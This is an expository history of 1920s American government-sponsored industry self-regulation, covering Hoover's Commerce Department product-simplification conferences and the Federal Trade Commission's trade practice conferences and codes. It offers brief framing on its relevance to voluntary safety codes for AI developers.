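# Government-sponsored industry self-regulation in the 1920s and its bearing on safety codes for AI developers

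## The turn to cooperation after the First World War

In government-sponsored self-regulation, competing firms write rules for their own industry, and a public authority convenes them, approves the rules or lends its name to them. Two arms of the United States government sponsored it on a large scale in the 1920s. The Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had created in 1914 to police unfair competition, invited whole industries to what became known as trade practice conferences and passed judgment on the codes of fair dealing they proposed. No statute provided for these meetings (Winerman and Kovacic, *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency*, 2010). The Department of Commerce, under Herbert Hoover from 1921 to 1928, worked with industry bodies to reduce the number of product varieties (a program called simplified practice), circulate statistics and draw up codes of ethics. The voluntary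 codes gave way in 1933 to compulsory ones under Franklin Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration. In the 2020s governments took a similar approach to artificial intelligence developers, sponsoring voluntary safety codes.

### Trade associations and the antitrust laws

A trade association is a group that competing firms in one industry form to act on shared concerns. It typically has officers, a paid staff and an annual convention. It may collect figures on production and prices, teach its members a common method of calculating costs, or define product names. Hoover (1952) recalled in *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover* that practically every American industry had one by the early 1920s.

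Much of this work is useful, above all to a small manufacturer who cannot pay for it alone. But competitors who meet to compare prices can easily agree on them too. The Sherman Act of 1890 is the federal law against monopolization and agreements in restraint of trade, and the courts came to use two tests to decide which agreements it covered. Under the per se rule, a court condemns a type of agreement without examining its effects, as the Supreme Court did in 1911 with agreements that bound dealers to a manufacturer's resale price. Under the rule of reason, which the Court announced the same year when it ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, judges weigh an agreement's effect on competition. Competitors who simply fixed a price together were therefore breaking the law, while those who mailed one another their price lists might or might not be.

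Congress added two statutes in 1914. The Clayton Act prohibited particular practices, including certain kinds of price discrimination and certain mergers. The Federal Trade Commission Act set up a commission of five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and gave it two main jobs, enforcement and investigation. Section 5 forbade "unfair methods of competition". To enforce it, the Commission issued a complaint against a firm, heard evidence and, if it found a violation, ordered the firm to stop. These orders were weak. Until 1938, a firm that ignored an order it had not challenged in court faced a penalty only if it also defied a court order to obey. Section 6 let the Commission obtain data from companies, investigate whole industries and publish what it found.

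The Act left "unfair methods of competition" undefined, and Winerman and Kovacic attribute the vagueness to the differing aims of its supporters. Woodrow Wilson's followers wanted to clear the way for new firms to challenge established ones. Theodore Roosevelt's wanted an agency to supervise big business, including its prices if necessary. A smaller group hoped that firms would learn from one another through trade associations. Each group could read its own aims into the text. In 1920 the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in a case about a seller of steel ties for cotton bales. It held that section 5 did not reach practices that the law had never before regarded as dishonest, oppressive or dangerous to competition. Even after this ruling, companies' lawyers still had to guess at much of what the phrase covered.

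### The war and the wish for advance approval

The government virtually suspended antitrust from the United States' entry into the First World War in April 1917 until the Armistice of November 1918, because mobilization required businesses to cooperate rather than compete. Bernard Baruch's War Industries Board had businesses work with one another and with the government, Hoover ran the Food Administration, and the government took over the railroads. The Federal Trade Commission spent much of the war working out costs for other agencies; its staff quadrupled and then fell by half. In 1918, Congress also passed the Webb-Pomerene Act, an antitrust exemption (a statute that shields specified agreements among competitors from liability) for export associations that registered with the Commission.

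Winerman and Kovacic judge that the wartime boards encouraged later cooperation and somewhat reduced the country's hostility to monopoly. For nineteen months, executives had planned output together at the government's request, something that would ordinarily have exposed them to prosecution. When peace returned, they had the habit and the contacts to keep cooperating, but no clear idea of how much cooperation was still lawful.

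The Federal Trade Commission gave businesses little guidance they could rely on. When Wilson proposed a commission, he promised business "the advice, the definite guidance and information" that such a body could supply. But the commissioners rarely explained why they had dropped a case, and their early orders against firms often contained very little reasoning. Associations could not rely on a commissioner's letter of approval either. Edward Hurley, a businessman among the first five commissioners, wrote as chairman to the printers' association, United Typothetae of America, approving its plans for uniform cost accounting and information sharing without consulting his colleagues. The Commission later disavowed the letter, but the printers continued to rely on it, and in 1923 the Commission unanimously ruled against them. The Commission found numerous instances in which an association had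 suggested a specific price, but the same letter would have given no firmer guarantee to an association that had not done so.

Trade statistics raised the same difficulty in the courts. In *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court condemned an "Open Competition Plan" under which the makers of a third of the country's hardwood exchanged their prices, stocks, production figures, customers' names and views of the future market. In the Maple Flooring case of 1925, the Court ruled against the government and, according to Winerman and Kovacic, left substantial room for sharing aggregated statistics. Between those rulings, trade associations had good reason to hesitate before circulating price data.

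### Hoover's theory of association

Hoover had made his name as a mining engineer and then as an organizer of food relief in Europe. His short book *American Individualism* (1922) argued that Americans stood to gain far more from cheaper production and distribution than from any new way of dividing what they already produced. He counted "over-reckless competition" among the causes of waste and thought that firms and farmers could remove some of it by working together. But he believed that only individuals invent and lead, so a scheme that stifled their initiative would destroy the wealth it meant to save. He made this point mainly about cooperatives, businesses that their members own jointly, but he also thought that any government action in the economy should protect equality of opportunity and preserve initiative.

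He called trade associations, labor unions, chambers of commerce and farm groups "variable mixtures of altruism and self-interest", and warned that if such groups came to dominate legislators the country would turn into "a syndicalist nation on a gigantic scale", meaning one ruled by organized economic interests. He wanted government to regulate against domination and unfair practices while staying out of the production and distribution of goods. Beyond that, he trusted to a growing "sense of service" and to the rather hopeful prediction that any group which imposed its will on the nation would thereby seal its own fate, but he offered no mechanism to ensure this.

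Hoover came closer to describing a mechanism in a speech of May 7, 1924, which he reprinted at length in his memoirs. He argued that modern industry crowds people together and multiplies the ways they can injure one another. Legislators respond with statutes, usually after the public has lost confidence that business will correct its own abuses. But legislation, he thought, is clumsy, cannot keep up with changing technology, and often does new damage. An industry that set its own standards could adjust them as its methods changed, and if it did the job well, government would have less reason to step in.

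For this to work, Hoover said, some organization had to set the standards, and there had to be "some sort of enforcement" against the small minority who would not follow them. He recognized that this minority drives others to adopt practices that everyone deplores. Trade associations could plausibly set the standards, since they had the technical knowledge and the membership. But for enforcement, Hoover had only the same associations, cooperating voluntarily. He conceded in his memoirs that his codes "did not squelch the crooks", though he thought they made life less agreeable for them. The theory seems weakest here, because firms under pressure have the most reason to break rules that cost money to follow, and those are also the rules the public most needs enforced.

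Hoover opposed cooperation on prices. He blamed Europe's cartels, groups of producers that fixed prices and divided markets, for the poor state of its factories, and he wrote in his memoirs that his department had condemned "Open Price Associations" as a price-fixing device. He drafted that account between 1933 and 1936, after New Deal officials had described their compulsory codes as an expansion of his ideas, so he had reason to overstate his differences with them. His chapter on business practices is also selective, recounting the Supreme Court's later ruling in favor of the associations but omitting the hardwood case they had lost. But Winerman and Kovacic, who have no such motive, also find that Hoover rejected price fixing while he was Secretary of Commerce.

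Hoover wanted trade associations to have more room to share figures, but he could not keep that information separate from prices. Figures that help a mill owner avoid overproduction can also help a dozen mill owners keep their prices level.

### The associative state and the picture of laissez-faire

Under Hoover's policy, which historians call associationalism, government encourages and advises private associations that regulate themselves, without commanding firms directly. Ellis Hawley used the phrase "associative state" in his account of the policy, an influential 1974 essay. According to the American Historical Association's obituary, *Ellis W. Hawley (1929–2020)*, Hawley argued that Hoover tried to reinvent the American state as an instrument for guiding business associations. Vinsel's *Virtue via Association* quotes Hawley's list of its tools, "promotional conferences, expert inquiries,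 and cooperating committees", which Hawley contrasted with public enterprise and legal coercion.

This is an interpretation, and historians have argued over how much it explains. Vinsel, who studied the National Bureau of Standards and its work on automobiles, thinks historians have still missed many varieties of this kind of government. Hart (1998), in *Herbert Hoover's Last Laugh*, considers the vision to be of enduring significance but adds that it never fully triumphed. Polsky and Tkacheva (2002), in *Legacies Versus Politics*, raise the sharpest doubts. They treat associationalism's appeal in the 1920s as symbolic and complain that historians who look for lasting policy legacies tend to play down ordinary politics and historical accident. It seems safest to use "associative state" for what Hoover was trying to build, and to leave open how much of it he built.

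Even so, Hawley's work helps correct the popular memory of the 1920s as a decade of laissez-faire. In 1922 Hoover wrote that Americans had "long since abandoned" laissez-faire, citing the regulation of public utilities and the laws against restraint of trade as proof. In his memoirs he added banks, railway rates, telephones, stockyards and grain exchanges to his examples of federal or state regulation, and he called the whole system "regulated individualism".

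Hoover was defending his own record, but the enforcement figures support much of his account. Winerman and Kovacic count 549 Federal Trade Commission cases in the four years from March 1921, 326 of them for deceiving consumers. The Commission brought cases against U.S. Steel, Eastman Kodak and the largest film company in the country. Congress subjected the stockyards to public-utility regulation in 1921.

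The popular picture is still partly true. Calvin Coolidge, who became president in 1923, was less inclined to interfere with business than Warren Harding had been, and hostile judges undid much of the Commission's work. In more than four decades, the Commission came closest to winning a merger case in 1922, when the companies in a steel deal abandoned it themselves. This record in court gave the Commission an obvious reason to try persuasion.

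### Supporters and opponents

Louis Brandeis came to favor trade associations from the opposite starting point to Hoover's. Brandeis, who had advised Wilson on the 1914 Act and later joined the Supreme Court, distrusted very large companies and believed that most of them were inefficient. But they had information that a small firm could match only by pooling its knowledge with others, so he wanted the Commission to promote uniform cost accounting and wanted competitors to learn from one another's costs and prices. When the Court condemned the hardwood plan in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States*, Brandeis (1921) dissented. He began with the structure of the industry. The plan's members were 365 separate and independent concerns with about 470 mills, in a region that had more than 9,000. They were a small fraction of the trade by number of mills, but the Court looked at their output,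 which was a third of the nation's hardwood. The disagreement about the plan has a lot to do with which measure one uses.

Nelson Gaskill, a commissioner from 1920 to 1925, wanted to change the law. Winerman and Kovacic relate that he asked for the Commission to have the power to approve a proposed agreement in advance, at least temporarily, subject to court review. This would have given businesses the assurance that Hurley's letter had failed to provide. Gaskill corresponded with Hoover and answered questions from trade associations that Hoover's office passed along. In 1924 Hoover suggested that he and Gaskill meet with like-minded officials to work out "an entire revision of the restraint of trade laws".

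Gaskill was also willing to go further than Hoover on prices. He thought that selling below cost was an unfair method of competition and that competitors should be free to agree not to do it. Whether such an agreement differs from a price floor depends on who calculates the cost, and how. But Gaskill had limits, and he drafted the order that barred the printers from circulating average costs together with instructions for turning those costs into selling prices.

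The Justice Department under Attorney General Harry Daugherty, by contrast, tried to persuade the courts that the Sherman Act strictly limited information sharing. The Commission was among those urging it to do so. Hoover objected, and complained in his memoirs that the Department's lawsuits frightened decent businessmen away from cooperating in the public interest. The Commerce and Justice Departments continued to disagree about what associations could do.

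Huston Thompson, a Wilson appointee who served from 1918 to 1926, was the most determined skeptic inside the Commission. He wanted vigorous prosecution and independent competitors. He conceded that many trade associations had "a fine spirit", but said he had never found one that exchanged prices openly and did not also either fix prices or cut production until the market stalled.

Whether or not he suspected a conspiracy, Thompson also objected to relying on an industry's definitions without evidence of how consumers understood them. In 1924 the Commission revised an order against a varnish maker that had sold as "shellac" a product containing relatively little shellac. The new order, based partly on a trade association's standards, required the word "compound" on mixtures in which shellac gum was not the main ingredient. Thompson and his colleague John Nugent opposed the change. Thompson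 observed that the industry had agreed on a definition, but nobody had testified about what consumers took "compound" to mean.

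## Commerce Department conferences to reduce product varieties

In November 1921 Hoover's Commerce Department set up a Division of Simplified Practice inside the National Bureau of Standards, its measurement laboratory, to run conferences on reducing product varieties. Makers, sellers and large buyers met, agreed on a short list of sizes worth keeping in regular stock, and left everything else to special order. The bureau's *Simplified Practice, Its Purpose and Application* (1935) describes standardization as technical work, in which people settle on the best design or quality for a purpose, and simplification as commercial work, in which the participants look at what already sells and drop most of the rest.

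Colleen Dunlavy's *Standard Sizes* traces the Commerce Department's method to Arch Shaw, a business publisher who ran the conservation unit of the War Industries Board during the First World War. Shaw pressed manufacturers in some 250 lines of business to save labor and materials for the army, largely by cutting varieties. The number of shoe leather colors, for example, fell from 81 to 3. His unit relied at first on patriotism and pledges, and later on the Board's power to withhold fuel and transport from firms that refused. These controls lapsed at the end of 1918, and in the depression of 1920–21 most industries went back to making whatever a customer would order.

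Dunlavy sees that relapse as a normal result of competition. Many manufacturers knew that variety raised their costs, but a firm that cut its line alone risked losing orders to a rival who still offered the odd sizes. Hoover offered them a neutral go-between and suggested that making an agreement with the Division, rather than directly with each other, would give them some protection against an antitrust suit.

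### From a request to a published list

Formally, every project began with a request from business, and the Division took no part in writing the list. But its staff sought out these requests, approaching more than 100 business groups in the first year. *The Department of Commerce Under Herbert Hoover 1921-1928* (Triebel, 1939) describes how the department would prompt someone in an industry to ask for a conference.

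An industry committee then surveyed the firms, asking each for a complete list of the varieties it had made over several years, the volume of each, any slow-selling items that mattered for special uses, and its opinion on which varieties could be dropped. Firms guard such figures, so one member of the industry served as "Secretary Hoover's representative" and encouraged the others to hand them over. About a fifth of the varieties tended to bring in about four-fifths of the sales, and the Division's staff came to treat this as an axiom.

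A general conference followed, usually at the Department of Commerce, where makers, distributors and users considered a proposed list. The users were mostly organizations that bought in bulk, such as highway departments and hotels. Dunlavy notes that the Division did not try to involve retail shoppers or labor. The organizers pressed for unanimity and usually got it in one meeting. Lumber needed several preliminary meetings, four general conferences and Hoover's personal intervention. Even then, the trade could agree only on two standard thicknesses for a planed one-inch board, 25/32 and 26/32 of an inch, and it did not settle on a single thickness until 1970.

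The Division mailed a report of the conference to the trade with an acceptance form, and a firm that signed adopted the listed sizes as its standard practice. Once the signers accounted for 80 percent of each group (makers, distributors and users), measured by volume, the department published the list under its own seal as a Simplified Practice Recommendation. Edwin Ely, who headed the Division for some thirty years, called the 80 percent "merely an arbitrary figure". Measuring by volume gave large firms more weight. As Dunlavy points out, where they dominated the sales survey, their sizes would be the ones chosen. A small maker of unusual sizes might then face an official list that it had never accepted.

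The form stated that the agreement was entirely voluntary and that signers would sometimes have to supply sizes off the list. Almost every recommendation took effect on a fixed date, so that firms that complied early would not lose customers to those still waiting. For grinding wheels, the dates were January 1, 1926, for new production and July 1 for existing stock. A standing committee, usually with no more than three members from each branch of the trade, then met about once a year to check how much of the industry's output matched the list and to revise the list. Revisions could also add sizes. In 1924 the steel drum industry kept 24 sizes and dropped 42. The National Bureau of Standards reported that the industry added one drum at a second conference in December 1927.

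Paint and varnish makers defeated the first proposal for their products, and the paper industry accepted only a list of sizes. By mid-1923 the Division had published just two recommendations, and the lumber, automobile and farm-implement industries were resisting its work. Its first chief, William Durgin, was dissatisfied with the progress but had no regulatory power to speed it up.

### Paving bricks and other products

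The makers of vitrified paving brick, a hard-fired brick for streets and rural highways, were the first to use the procedure. Stanley Knisely, an officer of their association, gave this account in the National Bureau of Standards' *Commercial Standards Monthly* (1930). In the summer of 1921 a representative of the association visited Hoover, who asked how many sizes and styles the industry made. The visitor thought "at least 15 and possibly 20". Hoover suggested a survey, and questionnaires covering 1911 to 1920 showed 66.

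Some of these bricks differed by only an eighth of an inch, which as far as Knisely could tell had no effect on how they wore. But changing the die that shaped the brick took the factory two hours, and each die cost $50. Some plants had to shut down because slow-selling bricks had filled all their storage space, and then might run short of the sizes customers wanted toward the end of the next paving season.

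According to the National Bureau of Standards, 11 of the 66 sizes accounted for more than 80 percent of sales. Manufacturers, distributors, engineers and highway officials met on November 15, 1921, and approved a shorter list. Sources disagree on how many sizes it included. The Bureau reports that the conference kept 11 sizes, the first revision cut them to 7 in March 1922, and later revisions cut them to 6. Knisely reports 21 sizes after the first meeting, 11 in March 1922 and 5 when he wrote. Triebel reports 11, then 5, then 4.

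The final figures could all be correct, since the committee revised the list every year and could add sizes as well as remove them. The figures for the first meeting are harder to reconcile. The Bureau's figure of 11 seems more likely, because those were the sizes the sales survey had singled out, though the Bureau was writing fourteen years later.

Other reductions ranged from drastic to modest:

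| Product | Varieties before | Varieties on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beds, springs and mattresses | 78 | 4 | Triebel |
| Range boilers (household hot-water tanks) | 130 | 13 | Triebel |
| Shovels, spades and scoops | 4,460 | 384 | Triebel |
| Hollow building tile | 36 | 20 | National Bureau of Standards |
| Grinding wheels, possible sizes | 715,200 | 255,800 | National Bureau of Standards |

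Before 1922, each bed manufacturer had its own standards, which one manufacturer complained were "perfectly useless so far as other bed manufacturers were concerned". The grinding-wheel figures overstate what any factory gave up, because they count every possible size of wheel across 414 shapes before the agreement and 144 after it.

All of these figures count sizes on a recommended list, and a factory could still make other sizes to special order. The paving-brick industry's reduction from 66 sizes to 6 therefore describes what it recommended better than what it made. The six sizes on the later list covered a little over 75 percent of demand, so perhaps a quarter of demand was still for other sizes.

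### Adherence and savings

After a slow start, the program grew quickly, from 45 published recommendations in mid-1926 to 117 by the end of 1929. Hoover put the number of articles covered at "probably three thousand", but his figure also includes standardization and counts individual articles, while the Division counted agreements.

Dunlavy reports that by the end of the decade, average adherence in the Division's surveys was 80 percent or more of production. Adherence for hollow building tile reached 89.54 percent in 1928, and about 90 percent of the output of beds and mattresses eventually fit the four agreed sizes. Triebel gives 82 percent as the share of industries that were keeping their agreements, but this is probably a misdescription of the same kind of average.

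Adherence to these voluntary rules was high, but the committees had picked the sizes that already sold best. Eleven varieties of paving brick had more than 80 percent of the market before the conference, and the 13 range boilers on the list already made up 90 percent of those in use. An industry could therefore report 80 or 90 percent adherence without having changed anything. To measure an agreement's effect, one would need the selected sizes' share of output before and after it, not just average adherence.

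The savings are even more doubtful. The usual figure is $250 million a year. By its own account, the National Bureau of Standards reached it by asking each industry what it had saved and adding up the answers it got, which came from only some of them. Most of the answers covered only manufacturers' savings, so the total could be too low. But the numbers came from the same trade bodies that had sponsored the agreements, and they had good reason to overstate them. Triebel repeats an estimate from the early 1920s that American industry wasted $10 billion a year. If both figures were right, simplified practice recovered about one-fortieth of the waste.

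Hoover was more careful in his reports to Congress, at least about the wider campaign against waste. He called the country's gains in efficiency "beyond any possibility of measurement" and did not claim the credit for his department.

The brick industry's estimate gives some idea of how such totals arose. In an article written for a contest named after Shaw, the program's most energetic promoter, Knisely estimated that taxpayers could save more than $2 million a year if thinner bricks were adopted everywhere. The federal Bureau of Public Roads had tested these bricks in 1926 and found them satisfactory. Knisely argued that the cut in sizes had led engineers to think about thickness. That may be so, but the saving would have come from using less clay per street. He also conceded that perhaps no manufacturer could accurately estimate what simplification itself had saved.

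Better evidence would compare firms that signed with firms that did not. Dunlavy cites one such comparison, published in 1928 by the secretary of the brick association. Using data for 1923 and 1925, he reported that output per worker was 26 percent higher among the firms that had accepted the list and that their average prices were 9.7 percent lower. This is some evidence of a benefit, but well-run plants may have been the most likely to sign. Overall manufacturing productivity rose about 10 percent between 1923 and 1927, and the Commerce Department attributed part of the rise to its campaign against waste, but factories were also converting to electric motors in those years. Dunlavy believes that simplification helped mass production spread, but she treats its effects on productivity and on the balance between large and small firms as open questions.

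Some manufacturers at the time objected because their business depended on offering variety, while others feared prosecution or distrusted government. Triebel relates that when the department invited makers of women's clothing to a conference, there was a general outcry that officials wanted to impose uniform dress. The department replied that it wanted only standard sizes.

The critics of uniformity had the weaker case, since few people want 66 varieties of paving brick. Whether shoppers would share in the savings was less certain. The National Bureau of Standards expected competition to force manufacturers to pass them on "sooner or later", but that holds only if firms that have met to agree on sizes keep competing on price.

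### Why firms kept to the lists

The agreements lasted much better than the wartime ones, although the department lacked control over fuel and transport comparable to the War Industries Board's. They lasted partly because a firm often gained by conforming once its customers and rivals had done so.

Suppose that offering one extra size costs a brick maker $3 a year in die changes and idle stock. While highway engineers still order many kinds of bricks, the extra size brings in $5, leaving the firm $2 ahead. Once most engineers specify the listed sizes, it brings in only $1, leaving the firm $2 behind. The firm will then drop the size out of self-interest, without any enforcement. The conference helps by getting everyone to change at about the same time, since no firm wants to go first but few want to be the last one stocking bricks that nobody orders.

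Much of the pressure to keep to the listed sizes came from buyers. The federal government was the country's largest customer, and the Federal Specifications Board, created in October 1921, generally required those sizes in government purchases. Many states, cities and industrial buyers adopted the federal specifications, which Hoover thought reinforced the whole program. The Division also appealed to purchasers directly. In its newsletter, the National Bureau of Standards promised "better value and steadier supply" to those who ordered simplified goods.

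Manufacturers had the strongest reason to adopt a common standard where parts had to fit together. Hoover recalled that each manufacturer had once cut its own screw threads, so a customer who needed a replacement had to go back to the original maker. Once other firms shared a common thread, a firm that kept its own pattern would make nuts that fit almost no other firm's bolts.

The incentive could also reverse in a slump, when an idle factory will take almost any order. The extra brick that was worth 1 might then be worth 4, and the firm would gain by bringing it back. The National Bureau of Standards described this happening in industry after industry. One company adds a variety to keep its plant running, its competitors follow, and the variety remains after the slump ends. Something similar had undone the wartime lists in 1920–21. Calling simplified practice "self-enforcing" is therefore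 a little too strong. The practice did not need penalties, but it did need a standing committee to prune the list and buyers who kept asking for what was on it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety measure costs a firm 5 a year, saves it 1 through fewer accidents on its own premises, and spares the public 20 in injuries. Each time a firm adopts the measure, the firm and the public together are 16 better off, but the firm itself is 4 worse off, however many of its rivals adopt it too. Even if they all do, the firm can gain 4 by quietly dropping out, and it may take some of their customers by charging less.

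Even if every member of an industry conference voted for such a measure and signed an acceptance, each would still gain by breaking it. That changes only if someone imposes an expected penalty of more than 4, buyers pay extra for the safer product, or the law makes firms bear enough of the public's losses. Following the lists of bricks and mattresses usually lowered a firm's costs, so the high adherence to them is poor evidence about voluntary rules of this second kind.

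### Bituminous coal

Bituminous coal, the soft coal that railways, factories and power stations burned, was a harder case for Hoover's cooperative approach. Hoover recalled that the war had left the industry with too many mines and miners. Peace reduced demand, and oil, natural gas and more efficient power stations reduced it further. Hoover's department was encouraging the more efficient stations, and the coal burned for each kilowatt-hour fell from 3 pounds in 1920 to 2.1 pounds in 1925. Coal prices fell below cost, and work was so irregular that many miners could not earn a decent living over the year.

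The obvious remedy was to close the surplus mines, but an owner who closed one would bear the whole loss while the owners who stayed open got better prices. Coal buyers had no reason to help either, since the glut kept coal cheap. A conference could hardly have persuaded particular owners to close their mines, even though it could easily have established that there were too many.

Hoover seems to have understood this, because his plan was not voluntary. He urged President Harding's Coal Commission to recommend a temporary tax on every ton of coal. The government would spend an equivalent sum to buy out the high-cost mines and support the men who lost their jobs. He justified this by pointing to the government's part in the wartime expansion. The Commission rejected the idea.

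Both the miners' union and the mine owners had learned to live with the disorder that Hoover wanted to cure. The union, under John L. Lewis, demanded a daily wage high enough to live on even when work was irregular, and it struck to get it. The owners did not always mind the strikes. By Hoover's account, a long stoppage created a shortage that pushed up prices, and the owners "reaped a temporary harvest" for some months after work resumed.

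When the nationwide strike of 1922 left households, railways and public utilities short of coal, Hoover had to improvise. He organized a voluntary limit on the price of coal from mines outside the strike area and arranged the distribution of the available supply. The limit cost mine owners money, since any owner with coal to sell could have charged more. Hoover claimed success in distributing the coal but did not say how well the owners kept to the price limit. He skipped the details, which he said mattered only for the "months of worry" they represented.

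Hawley, the historian of the associative state, treats the coal dispute as a seven-year clash between Hoover's values and the attitudes of a large, badly functioning industry. He considers it an important milestone in Hoover's thinking about how to combine cooperation with competition, but it did much less for the mines. Coolidge was sure that the industry would correct itself if left alone, and Hoover conceded that the boom of 1928–29 "temporarily" proved him right.

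## How a Federal Trade Commission conference produced an industry code

Hoover's conferences dealt mostly with questions about products, such as how many sizes of brick to make. The Federal Trade Commission held conferences about conduct, such as what a firm could put on a label, what gifts it could give a customer's purchasing agent, and whether it could hire away a rival's employees. But the Commission also enforced the law, and it might later bring a case against a firm for something a conference had condemned. So it had to decide which of an industry's resolutions restated the law and which expressed only the industry's preferences.

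### From submittals to conferences

The Commission's first attempt at informal settlement failed. Holt (1922), in *The Federal Trade Commission*, relates that for two years it dropped many cases once the firm promised to stop, then published a "conference ruling" on the point, without names, to guide others. It stopped issuing the rulings because they had little effect and could not support an enforcement proceeding. Formal cases usually failed on appeal. By the end of June 1921, the courts had ruled against the Commission in fifteen of the seventeen appeals they had decided.

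In 1919 the Federal Trade Commission began to hold what it called trade practice submittals. It held them when it received many complaints, usually from people in a trade, about practices common throughout that trade. Representatives of the industry debated the practices in public with the Commission present, then submitted their conclusions. The Commission made no ruling and did not consider itself bound by the conclusions, but it treated them as "prima facie law merchant" for the industry. The law merchant was the body of customs that traders developed among themselves and courts later applied.

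No statute specifically provided for submittals, so an industry's conclusions had no legal force of their own. They were presumably still useful as evidence. After the Supreme Court narrowed section 5 in 1920, an industry's own judgment that a practice was dishonest could help the Commission make its case.

Holt considered the paper industry's results typical. After two meetings, 600 dealers and manufacturers of book and writing paper signed a pledge to call paper "hand-made" only if it was made by hand, and to write "linen finish" where the linen was only a surface effect. They also agreed not to give domestic paper a foreign place name without adding that it came from the United States. Sellers of oil, macaroni, knit goods and used typewriters also held submittals in these early years.

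Submittals cost the Federal Trade Commission far less than formal complaints. In its annual report for the year to June 1925, the commission counted five submittals and put its spending on submittals at $606, compared with about $223,600 on formal complaints (Federal Trade Commission, 1925). The $606 probably excludes the commissioners' own time, but the gap is still large. Winerman and Kovacic count only some 35 litigators on the staff.

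By the following year's report, the Federal Trade Commission (1926) was using the name "trade practice conferences", and in 1926 it created a separate division to run them. The division was part of a wider change of policy, which the Federal Trade Commission (1927) described as "helping business to help itself". The Commission had also begun to settle most minor cases by stipulation, in which a firm agreed to stop the disputed conduct and the Commission published the result without naming the firm. It had abandoned a similar practice a decade earlier.

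The new division soon had outside support. California made violating the Commission's rules on butter, cheese and eggs a ground for revoking a produce exchange's license. In May 1927 the Chamber of Commerce of the United States urged every trade to form a committee to look for abuses and work with the Commission to end them.

### From application to published rules

The Federal Trade Commission (1929) described the mature procedure in its report for 1928–29. A representative group, such as a trade association, applied for a conference. The division then made a preliminary inquiry into whether the practices were unfair to competitors or against the public interest, and whether a conference was the best way to deal with them. It also gauged interest in the rest of the industry. If enough firms wanted a conference, the Commission chose a time and place and invited the whole industry.

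A commissioner presided, usually with the division's director, M. Markham Flannery, or one of his assistants. To preserve the meeting's voluntary character, the Commission encouraged participants to elect their own secretary. The participants discussed the practices they wanted to end, drafted resolutions and voted on each separately. Most conferences seem to have finished in a day.

The grocery trade was too large and too divided for this, so the Commission asked the leading national associations of manufacturers, wholesalers, retailers and chain stores to appoint a committee to draft resolutions beforehand. Seven associations did so. More than 700 people came to the conference in Chicago on October 24, 1928. The chain stores took no active part because, their representative explained, their organization was too new.

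After the vote, the division sent the resolutions to the Commission, which could approve, reword or reject them. In one early submittal, the Commission went against a unanimous vote. In October 1924, 34 printing firms met in New York to name a process in which they dusted wet ink with powdered resin and heated it until the lettering stood up from the page. They all voted for "engraved or embossed effects". But the Commission had granted the meeting on condition that traditional engravers, who used copper plates and steel dies, could take part, and twelve came. The engravers objected that the name would deceive the public, and the Commission agreed.

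More often the Commission changed the wording. The grocers had resolved that selling an article at or below delivered cost was unfair, except on special occasions for recognized economic reasons. The Commission replaced this with a rule that condemned sales below cost only if the seller meant to injure a competitor and the sales reduced competition. A grocer who regularly sold coffee at cost to attract shoppers would have broken the first version but probably not the second.

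The Commission was not always consistent about what it struck out. In July 1929 it deleted a resolution by barn equipment makers that approved sending their current price lists to the entire industry. A year earlier it had accepted the millwork industry's rule on distributing price lists.

The wait for a decision after a conference varied. The fur trade had its rules in 24 days, while Western dealers in butter, eggs, cheese and poultry waited eleven months.

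Some industries then collected signatures. In January 1926 the Commission approved rules for describing furniture, which 23 of the largest retailers in New York City had signed. It wrote to 1,650 manufacturers asking them to sign as well. By July 1927, 938 had done so, and about 75 firms to which the rules applied had refused. Many of the others made metal or upholstered furniture, which the rules did not cover. The steps the Commission described in 1929 did not include signing, so it probably asked for signatures only in certain industries. It could still act against firms that refused to sign, and it brought cases against some that went on misdescribing their goods.

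### Why the Commission sorted rules into two groups

By the late 1920s the Commission was dividing most codes into two parts. It approved Group I rules and undertook to enforce them because they condemned practices it believed were already illegal. It accepted Group II rules only as an "expression of the trade", meaning the industry's own view of good practice. Breaking a Group II rule was not in itself illegal.

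The division grew out of the submittals of 1924 and 1925. In July 1924 manufacturers of band instruments asked the Commission to approve their code of ethics. They had been secretly giving instruments, discounts and salaries to well-known musicians, whose choice of instrument the public took for an honest preference. The code ended these subsidies. It also barred the signers from allowing customers more for a trade-in than the used instrument was worth.

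The Commission approved the part about subsidies and said it would act on violations. It "received" the rest only as the industry's opinion. It did not explain the distinction, but a possible reason is that a secret payment to a musician misleads the public and a generous trade-in is just a discount.

It gave its reasons the following year, after a submittal in Omaha for makers of the serum and virus that farmers used to protect hogs against cholera. The Commission accepted that five of the practices they condemned were unfair methods of competition:

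- enticing away a competitor's employees, or inducing them to break their contracts
- false advertising
- disparaging competitors
- obtaining business by threats
- price discrimination of the kind that the Clayton Act prohibited

The Commission only took note of the other twenty resolutions, which condemned practices such as lavish entertainment, free syringes, rebates and guarantees against a fall in price. The majority observed that several of these practices consisted only of offering a better price, better terms or better service, and warned that "an agreement not to compete in these particulars is contrary to law".

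Huston Thompson and John Nugent dissented. They wanted the Commission to condemn eight more of the practices, including rebates and excessive gifts. They argued that small manufacturers could not afford these inducements and would go out of business, leaving farmers at the mercy of the large ones. They also had no doubt that farmers were already paying for the inducements in the price of serum. Charles Hunt replied for the majority that a rebate was just a lower price, and that farmers who bought through their own organizations were getting the benefit.

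Thompson's position is odd, since he was the commissioner most suspicious of trade associations. He seems to have cared more about keeping small competitors alive than about the discounts that farmers might lose. Hunt had the stronger argument about price. But the majority's solution was awkward too. The majority told the industry that agreeing to give up these forms of competition would be illegal, and then formally received twenty resolutions, many of which condemned those same forms of competition.

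Some Group II rules did not raise this problem. In its report for 1927–28, the Federal Trade Commission (1928) explained that it could not commit to enforcing two edible-oil industry rules because it could not predict the results in every case. Under one rule, packers or distributors were to put their name and address on the container, and under the other, they were to give the true name of the oil. Omitting an address, for example, was not necessarily an unfair method of competition.

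These rules, from the reports for 1927–28 and 1928–29, are fairly typical of the two groups:

| Industry and year of conference | A rule in Group I | A rule in Group II |
|---|---|---|
| Edible oil, 1927 | Do not use slack-filled containers | Put the packer's or distributor's name and address on the container |
| Shirting fabrics, 1927 | Do not misbrand cloth | Limit the quantity of free samples |
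| Hickory handles, 1928 | Mark each striking-tool handle with its correct grade | Settle disputes amicably |
| Face brick, 1929 | Do not show a buyer a building and falsely claim to have supplied its bricks | Do not ship bricks on consignment |
| Cheese assemblers, 1929 | Do not engage in commercial bribery | Accept cheese only in clean, sanitary containers |

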